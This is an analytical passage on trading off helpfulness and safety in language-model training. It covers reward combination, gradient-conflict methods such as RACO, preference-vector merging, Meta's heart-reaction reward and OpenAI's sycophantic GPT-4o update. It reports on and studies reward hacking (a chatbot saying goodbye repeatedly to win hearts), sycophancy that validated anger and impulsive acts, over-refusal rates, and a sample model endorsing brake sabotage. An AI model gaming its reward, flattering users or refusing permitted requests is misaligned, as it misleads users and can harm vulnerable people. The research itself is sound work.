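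Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also can't correct a mistake in either one. If the safety model gave the risky fireworks answer 0.8 instead of 0.2, that answer's reward would be 0.72, enough to beat the partial answer. The safety model could also score a good answer too low. Suppose it gives the full answer to the household cleaner question only 0.4 because the answer mentions toxic gas. Even with a helpfulness score of 0.95, the full answer would get a reward of 0.38, less than the 0.5 for a vague answer that scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 1.0 on safety.

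The helpfulness model may also overrate a kind, well-written redirection when a direct answer would have been safe, because both can earn a high score. Training would then produce a model that still refuses too often, but more politely.

### Independent tests

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Its main score is a stricter version of OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness scores. A safe answer gets its helpfulness score, and an unsafe one gets zero. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored highest at 0.56, and the average was 0.42. Models can't be expected to reach 1, because there is little safe help to give on a malicious request. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 even on the dual-use prompts.

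The researchers then sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. On average across models, direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, and answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task were unsafe only 19% of the time.

The models may have kept to generalities on the most dangerous prompts, so these figures don't prove that vagueness makes an answer riskier. But they suggest that leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe, since a general explanation can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. This matters for OpenAI's method, which defines a safe completion as high-level guidance without operational detail. GPT-5's offer of a supplier checklist is closer to the safer approach.

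Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how it should respond. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. In those cases it could identify the risk but had still included unsafe detail in its original answer.

Wording still affects whether models answer safely, as it did with o3. The researchers phrased each dual-use prompt in five ways. On average, models answered all five versions safely for 53% of the prompts, and gave both safe and unsafe answers for 25%. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.4, which generated the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the answers, were also among the models tested.

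*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) reports much lower scores for images. Models were shown pictures of written instructions such as "How to make a bomb?" and asked only for a description. To count as a safe completion, the answer had to describe the harmless parts and warn about the danger without repeating the harmful text. The GPT-5 family had the highest average, at 7.9%. The full GPT-5 model scored 2.2% because it described almost every image without doing more. Reading out a dangerous question gives far less help than answering it, so the low scores may mostly reflect missing warnings.

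### Changing a refusal as the model writes it

A developer can also make refusals more useful without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting the model's activations while it writes. The method calculates one direction from the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and those it answers, and a second from the difference between refusals with and without an explanation.

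If a prompt's activations point towards refusal on average, the system adds both directions. The push towards refusal is strongest at the start and fades, while the push towards explanation and alternatives grows. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal push is at half its initial strength and the other is at 1.5 times its initial strength.

In tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, this produced more constructive refusals of harmful requests while preserving performance on harmless ones. But the system only intervenes when the model already leans towards refusing, so it leaves any other answers to harmful requests unchanged.

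### Later OpenAI models

In OpenAI's tests of biology answers, the balance between safety and over-refusal has shifted from one model to the next. The table combines results, in per cent, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe answers | 96.1 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
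| Dual-use: safe answers | 95.5 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Benign: no over-refusal | 69.6 | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI greatly reduced over-refusal but lost some safety. Astra regained that safety but over-refuses slightly more than Sol. The trade-off therefore persists, but Astra beats both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on all three measures. This improvement can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone, because OpenAI also improved its training against jailbreaks.

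The Astra system card calls its main safety measure the "safe completion rate". It measures only how often the model's answers and actions stay within the rules, so even a bare refusal can count as a safe completion. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk situations. The model then withholds more on dual-use biology. This lets OpenAI be more cautious with a suspicious account without training a separate model or restricting everyone else.

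## Handling the conflict inside the model's weights

Sums, limits and products of scores all combine the objectives into a single number, and training adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) to raise that number. A developer can instead keep the objectives separate for longer. One way is to compute the parameter update that would improve each objective, then look for one update that works for both. Another is to train a separate copy of the model for each objective, then combine the copies' parameters.

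### When two gradients conflict

An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. It contains one number per parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step along it. (Papers that minimize a loss give the gradient the opposite sign, but this doesn't affect whether two gradients conflict.)

The dot product of a step and an objective's gradient multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small step improves the objective, and if it is negative, the step makes it worse. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because following one then harms the other's objective.

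Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (4, 1) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4 + 1 = −3. The table shows the approximate effect of moving the parameters by 0.1 times each direction.

| Direction of the step | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient (4, 1) | +1.70 | −0.30 |
| Harmlessness gradient (−1, 1) | −0.30 | +0.20 |
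| Average of the two (1.5, 1) | +0.70 | −0.05 |
| Adjusted average (0.86, 1.64) | +0.51 | +0.08 |

The average harms harmlessness because the helpfulness gradient is longer and dominates it. The adjusted average gives up some helpfulness and improves both objectives.

### Conflict-averse updates

The last row comes from a method called CAGrad, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, developed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches nearby for the step $d$ that most improves whichever objective gains least:

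$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

The setting $c$ limits how far the step can depart from the average. With $c = 0$, the method is ordinary training on the average. The example uses $c = 0.5$.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to language models. Their method, RACO, needs no reward model. Its inputs are a starting model, pairs of answers labelled separately for each objective, and a weight $w_i$ for each objective. It trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

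$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the answer that objective $i$ favours and $y_i^-$ is the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward model's score replaced by a measure of how much more likely the policy is than the frozen copy to give the answer.

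For each batch of pairs, RACO computes every objective's gradient and adds them using the developer's weights, which gives $g_0$. It then finds the mix of gradients, with coefficients $p_i$, that CAGrad would add to help the worst-off objective. Any coefficient above the objective's own weight comes down to that weight. Finally, RACO rescales the clipped mix $\tilde{G}$ and adds it:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}$$

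The clipping is there because CAGrad may put most of its correction into an objective the developer considers minor. In a small example from the paper, an objective with a weight of 0.05 gets a coefficient of 0.69, which clipping cuts to 0.05. The losses after 100 steps show the effect (lower is better):

| | Minor objective | Main objective | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
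| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO ends up between the other two. It protects the minor objective better than the weighted sum does, but the total is slightly worse. But clipping doesn't always limit the correction. In the two-parameter example, the whole correction goes to harmlessness, so halving its coefficient and then rescaling the mix has no effect.

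Chen and colleagues prove that, with smooth losses and small enough steps, any point where training settles is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change improves every objective at once. It is also a critical point of the weighted loss, so the developer's weights still affect the result. However, a very different model might be better on every objective. The case for RACO depends on experiments, because ordinary training on the weighted sum has the same guarantee and the proven bound on how fast training settles is tightest with no correction ($c = 0$).

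### RACO's safety results

The researchers trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3-4B on the BeaverTails comparisons. They compared RACO with AMoPO, which adjusts the balance between objectives during training, and with DPO applied to a weighted sum of the losses. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving harmlessness priority.

With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the judgments in each of the eight comparisons. With equal weights (0.5), the range was 47% to 71%. At 0.2, RACO won less than half of the judgments in three comparisons, with a low of 43%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, so each comparison probably used about 166 judgments. With that many, any result between 42% and 58% could be due to chance. By that standard, RACO clearly won half of the comparisons at weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and clearly lost none at any weight.

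RACO also achieved a better trade-off when helpfulness and harmlessness were scored separately at five weightings of the two objectives. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, RACO was slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful. But the researchers tuned $c$ for each group of models and left most other training settings at their defaults, so the baselines may have had less tuning.

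In sample answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the harmlessness weight used in training changed how the model refused a sexual request but made little difference on a harmless prompt. Asked for a sexual scene between two adults, the model trained with a weight of 0.8 only said that it couldn't help. The model trained with a weight of 0.5 also declined, but offered a romantic scene about the characters' feelings instead. In the harmless prompt, a user had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended that nothing had happened. Both versions advised apologizing, listening and taking responsibility. The 0.5 version was more cheerful, though it also told the user that accidentally kicking someone is "never the right thing to do".

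Another example compares the methods at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. A user planned to break the brakes on an annoying person's bike. AMoPO's model called this a great plan and suggested making the brakes less effective. The weighted-sum model warned of trouble, then asked whether the other person knew how to repair brakes. RACO's model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

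### Comparison with a well-tuned weighted sum

Older research gives reason to be cautious about special gradient methods. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages. They compared several of these methods with weighted sums of the two languages' losses, using many different weights. For French and Chinese, every special method ended on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights these methods gave each language hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much as if the weights were fixed.

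Computing a separate gradient for each language also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using the same computing time to train a larger model with a weighted sum improved results in both languages. Xin and colleagues attribute some of the gains in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. When they tried only three learning rates (the size of each training step), results varied six to seven times as much with the rate as with the random seed.

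Finding good weights takes extra computation too, usually several training runs, as *AutoScale* (2025) points out. Results also differ by task. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), tuned weights beat every special method on one set of image tasks, while gradient methods did well on another.

The evidence from language models is mixed too. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of MGDA, an older method that looks for a training step that improves every objective, was sometimes unstable and worse than a weighted sum. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) improved on MGDA and compared their version with equal weights. For Gemma-2-2B, the new method's lead in net win rate (wins minus losses) was only 0.3 to 0.7 points on each of four objectives. The researchers didn't tune the baseline's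 weights, and harmlessness wasn't among the objectives.

Lu and Jiang did vary the fixed weights in their test of following instructions, where word count stands in for helpfulness.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Fixed weights favouring helpfulness | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

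With the weights in the middle row (0.55, 0.25 and 0.20), the model had nearly the same helpfulness and conciseness as with MGDA, and it followed more instructions.

Lu and Jiang also measured the angles between the objectives' gradients in their mathematics experiments. The gradients rarely conflicted, even in models whose accuracy fell while clarity and conciseness improved. A method that only corrects negative dot products would have had little to correct. RACO's results remain the best evidence that gradient methods can help with safety, since its baseline also covered a range of weights. But the comparison needs to be repeated with RACO and the baseline tuned equally carefully.

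### Training apart and merging afterwards

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* keeps the objectives out of each other's training altogether. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, then made two copies for each objective. They trained one copy with DPO on the original comparisons and the other on the same comparisons with the labels swapped. This produced a helpful and an unhelpful model, and a harmless and a harmful one. Subtracting the parameters of each opposite pair gives the preference vectors:

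$$\phi_H = \theta_{H+} - \theta_{H-}, \qquad \phi_S = \theta_{S+} - \theta_{S-}$$

The final model is the base plus both vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_H\, \phi_H + \eta_S\, \phi_S$$

The unhelpful and harmful copies add information, because training on swapped labels doesn't simply reverse the original change. Without them, the harmlessness score of the merged Llama 3.1-8B fell from 3.25 to 1.27.

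A developer can change the coefficients in seconds without retraining. Raising or lowering them changed safety and helpfulness fairly smoothly, and a value of about 1 worked best for both. Adding a new preference requires two more copies of the base model but doesn't change the existing vectors.

The table compares the results for Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10 and estimated refusals on 817 harmless questions. BFPO and "safe first" are both forms of DPO that combine the two sets of labels into one objective. Reward Soup also merges separately trained models, but trains them by reinforcement learning.

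| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (joint) | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 h |
| BFPO (joint) | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 h |
| Safe first (joint) | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 h |
| Reward Soup (merged) | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 h |
| Preference vectors (merged) | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 h |

Preference vectors led to half as many refusals as Safe RLHF, but somewhat less harmlessness. In a small human evaluation, they had win rates of 78% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, compared with 32% and 55% for Safe RLHF.

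Merging doesn't explain the lower refusal rate, though, because refusals rose from 10% to 70% when the researchers made the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Compared with the two joint methods that also use DPO, which is a fairer comparison, merging improved both helpfulness and harmlessness but increased refusals by about half and took four times as long. The researchers didn't test a jointly trained weighted sum with tuned weights, which might have narrowed the gap.

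### What separate teams have to share

RACO needs every objective's comparisons in the same training run, because each step depends on the gradients of all the objectives. A safety team and a helpfulness team would have to pool their data, agree beforehand on how much weight to give each objective, and train again whenever either team changed its labels. Each new weighting they wanted to try would also need its own run.

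With preference vectors, the teams only need to start from the same base model. Each team can keep its data private, which matters if the safety examples are confidential. Both teams have to retrain their vectors when the company replaces the base model. The safety team also has to train a deliberately harmful model. It has to secure both that model and the harmlessness vector, since subtracting the vector makes a model more harmful.

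Some methods suit a company whose safety team works on a model after the helpfulness team has finished. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety gradient that points along directions associated with general abilities. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) traces most of the loss in general abilities to changes in a small group of attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. Its method therefore limits which parameters safety training may change. For both methods, the safety team needs some way to identify what to protect, but it doesn't need the helpfulness team's entire training run.

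Researchers have yet to test merging realistically with separate teams, because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in the preference-vector experiments came from the same dataset. Separately trained vectors can also interfere with each other in the merged model. Adding vectors for psychological support and honesty to a smaller Llama model lowered its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. A safety team would therefore have to retest the merged model every time another team added a vector.

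## When user feedback and engagement metrics join the objectives

A company with a public chatbot can use product metrics, such as thumbs-up ratings, heart emojis and return visits, in two ways. In training, it can use a model that predicts users' reactions as another source of reward, alongside the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Before a launch, it can treat a better A/B test result as a reason to release the new model.

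If a company uses the same metric for training and A/B testing, the A/B test becomes a much weaker check. In the invented cleaner example, the full answer has a combined score of 2.2 and gets six thumbs-ups per 100 users, while the short, friendly reply has a score of 0.6 and gets nine. If the developer adds 0.6 points for each thumbs-up per 100 users, the full answer scores 5.8 and the short reply 6.0, so training favours the reply that leaves out most of the dangerous pairs. The A/B test then shows 50% more thumbs-ups, which confirms that training raised the metric but is not evidence that users got better answers.

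### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one metric in both ways for its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, had a clear meaning and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as a proxy for satisfaction, counting users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, but it doesn't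 show that hearts make people stay, because people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so a realistic increase would predict almost no change in retention.

Han and colleagues then trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on a million examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%. On later conversations, P[Love] scored an answer with a heart higher than an answer without one about 85% of the time.

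To test whether P[Love] could inform launch decisions, the researchers scored ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests. The researchers concluded that Meta could use P[Love], alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to block models that would get fewer hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten models directly on hearts. Once P[Love] is used as a reward, training favours the answers that it overrates, and the correlation may no longer hold.

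### What the extra reward cost

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, with adversarial prompts for the safety model and prompts from Meta AI users for P[Love]. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and trained on the highest-scoring one.

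| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

In the live test, each model answered at least a million prompts. At baseline, one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller, 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomly assigned users to the models rather than individual prompts, and one user can leave many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the 9.7% gain could be due to chance.

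Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores have a clear meaning, so the losses in helpfulness that Han and colleagues describe as 4% and 16% are hard to interpret as percentages. The gap of 0.25 between the original model and the most heart-seeking model means that a rater would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. Against the middle model, the figure is about 52%.

Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, so some of that increase may be chance. Still, one would expect some increase, because adding a weight of 0.3 for Love cut safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 23%, although safety's own weight stayed the same. The researchers similarly attribute the losses to less optimization being left for the other objectives. They also found that Love scores correlated positively with helpfulness scores and negatively with safety scores. Helpfulness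 declined anyway, so a positive correlation between two rewards doesn't guarantee that training on one will preserve the other.

The extra reward mainly changed the model's tone. Answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to make the model more accurate.

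### A habit of saying goodbye

Meta's users often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The users may have been happy with the whole conversation, but the heart is recorded as a label on the last message. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye without waiting for the user to leave.

The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% without the Love reward to 2.8% when that reward had its highest weight. When a user typed gibberish, the model trained with the highest weight replied with a goodbye turn after turn. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task better.

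Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but "bye" had already risen to 2.0% there. In one of their samples, that model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both Love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A developer who watched only for repeated goodbyes would miss much of the change.

The researchers limited the problem by choosing a lower weight. For future work, they suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye could then still earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello. Liu and colleagues similarly rewarded short mathematical answers only if the answers were correct.

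### Why valid refusals score badly

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. A person who is refused something harmful has little reason to send a heart. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 gets a heart but only one refusal in 10,000 does, an accurate classifier will give refusals about a tenth of the usual score. That score is a correct prediction, but it is a mistake to use it as a measure of quality, because a refusal can protect the user or someone else without pleasing anyone. The labels add to the problem, since an answer without a heart gets a 0 whether the user disliked it or just moved on.

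Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that made P[Love] work against safety, but the bias hardly changed. The bias likely comes from much of the data, not just a limited set of bad examples. After the filter removes the dangerous conversations, the remaining data still contains many answers that decline, correct or disappoint the user, and few of those have hearts. Filtering also can't add the missing examples of well-handled refusals that users liked.

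Meta's researchers left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. But the safety model and P[Love] scored answers to different prompts, so this could work only if caution learned on adversarial prompts carried over to everyday conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

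The result was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem.

Testing each change separately can miss this kind of weakening. In a hypothetical model, flattery stays under control as long as the primary reward has at least half of the total weight. The primary reward has a weight of 1, and the older signals add up to 0.4. Adding one new signal with a weight of 0.3 leaves the primary reward with 59% of the total, so each new signal would pass if tested alone. Adding three such signals leaves it with 43%, so the combination fails. OpenAI's case was more complicated because its memory and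 data changes weren't rewards.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, the best performer was a version employees came to call HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The rate of daily and weekly returns had by then become an important measure for the product team.

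User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first through the thumbs ratings in training and then through the choice among the finished candidates. That choice is also optimization, because if several versions are equally useful, selecting by approval will tend to favor the one that flatters users most.

The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members thought HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described the warning more vaguely. It acknowledged that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion took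 place outside the formal tests.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it, so the team had no sycophancy score to weigh against the A/B results. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between favorable metrics and its testers' impressions, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

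### Rollback and new release rules

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

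OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time and find it irritating by the tenth. But the public complaints don't show that most users disliked the update, because the people who complained were not a random sample. The answers themselves are stronger evidence against the update, because they violated OpenAI's written rules whether or not users liked them.

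According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its public explanation, the company blamed several changes and called this an early assessment. Training the same update without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed.

The rollback didn't remove the problem completely. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic.

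The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and HH was in use for only a few days. But they do show that return visits are a flawed measure of success, because some people in distress came back every day for hours. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse, but either way, a metric based on return visits counts these users as satisfied.

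Such harm is also hard to see in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users per model, that would be about seven people per group. Even if the new model made all seven worse, the overall approval rate would hardly change, and might rise if they liked its answers.

OpenAI announced that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates and explain known limitations more clearly.

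These changes give testers' objections more influence on the launch decision, but OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings in training. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could discourage flattery that quickly becomes annoying, but not flattery that makes people want to return. This plan is also difficult to carry out. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than immediate reactions.

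### Training against sycophancy

Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem and that fixing it would require substantial changes to training. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI made reducing sycophancy a separate training objective. It scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the faster model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The A/B results make it less likely that the model had just learned to do well on the fixed test. But if OpenAI used similar graders for training and measurement, both results could miss forms of flattery that the graders don't recognize.

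User reactions still influence GPT-5 through its router, which decides which model answers each request. OpenAI trains the router partly on which answers users prefer and when they switch models, and partly on measured correctness.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

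Some users found the safer model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had improved its safety measurements, but its commercial incentive to bring users back was as strong as before.

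GPT-4o itself remained available to some users until February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at the time.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI and models trained on thumbs ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though the rate was generally lower in other subjects. Relationship support was also among the areas where Meta's Love reward increased hearts most. A developer who tests only the average conversation may therefore miss the subjects where flattery is most common and most rewarded.

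### Another disagreement between tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, describes another launch where live results looked better than an offline test. The test simulated long conversations with difficult users. The share of answers about self-harm that complied with OpenAI's rules fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers during online experiments. It released the update and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

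This was a better-informed decision than the one about HH. OpenAI had a specific test for the problem, published the decline, and looked for bad answers in the live data instead of relying on whether users were pleased. The two models scored almost the same on its standard self-harm test, at 93.7% and 93.4%. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so their error rates don't represent normal use.

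But an online experiment can easily miss a rare harm if it includes too few conversations. In the simulations, the share of answers that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Suppose the real rate also tripled, from two to six dangerous conversations per million. If each model handled 100,000 conversations in the experiment, the most likely result would be no dangerous conversations with either model. Finding no increase would therefore be weak evidence that the new model was no worse.

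### What users can tell a developer

The case for user feedback is that the person who asked a question often knows whether the answer solved the problem, while raters judge other people's conversations by a company's guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters can't represent the varied goals and values of everyone who uses a chatbot. A company that ignored its users could build a model that follows the guidelines but is frustrating to use.

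The simple form of the feedback isn't a serious obstacle. Han and colleagues took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and kept only one answer from each, with a yes-or-no label. A reward model trained on these answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better answer than one trained on the pairs. The labels came from paid raters, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a heart or thumbs-up from a user measures the right thing.

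Negative feedback can be especially useful for finding faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, although users can also give one to a valid refusal or an unwelcome correction. To tell these cases apart, a developer can check the answer before deciding what the model should learn from it.

OpenAI's August 2026 tests use complaints in this way. One test set consists of conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The new models respond to the same conversations, and a separate language model with web access checks their claims. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this set than GPT-5.5 Instant. Users' complaints help the developer find errors, but their approval doesn't determine which answers count as correct. The method is less suited to finding sycophancy, because people seldom flag an answer that agrees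 with them.

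## Safety classifiers around a finished model

A safety classifier is separate from the model whose requests and answers it checks, so a developer can update it without retraining the model. But the classifier scores only risk, so its blocking decisions reflect the loss to users who get no answer only if the developer took that loss into account when choosing the rules and the blocking threshold.

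Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how this works in practice, because the company changed its classifiers several times and explained most of the changes.

### How the classifiers read a conversation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage check for hacking. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. This saves computation because the larger classifier reads only what the probe passes on, but harmful conversations that the probe misses never reach it.

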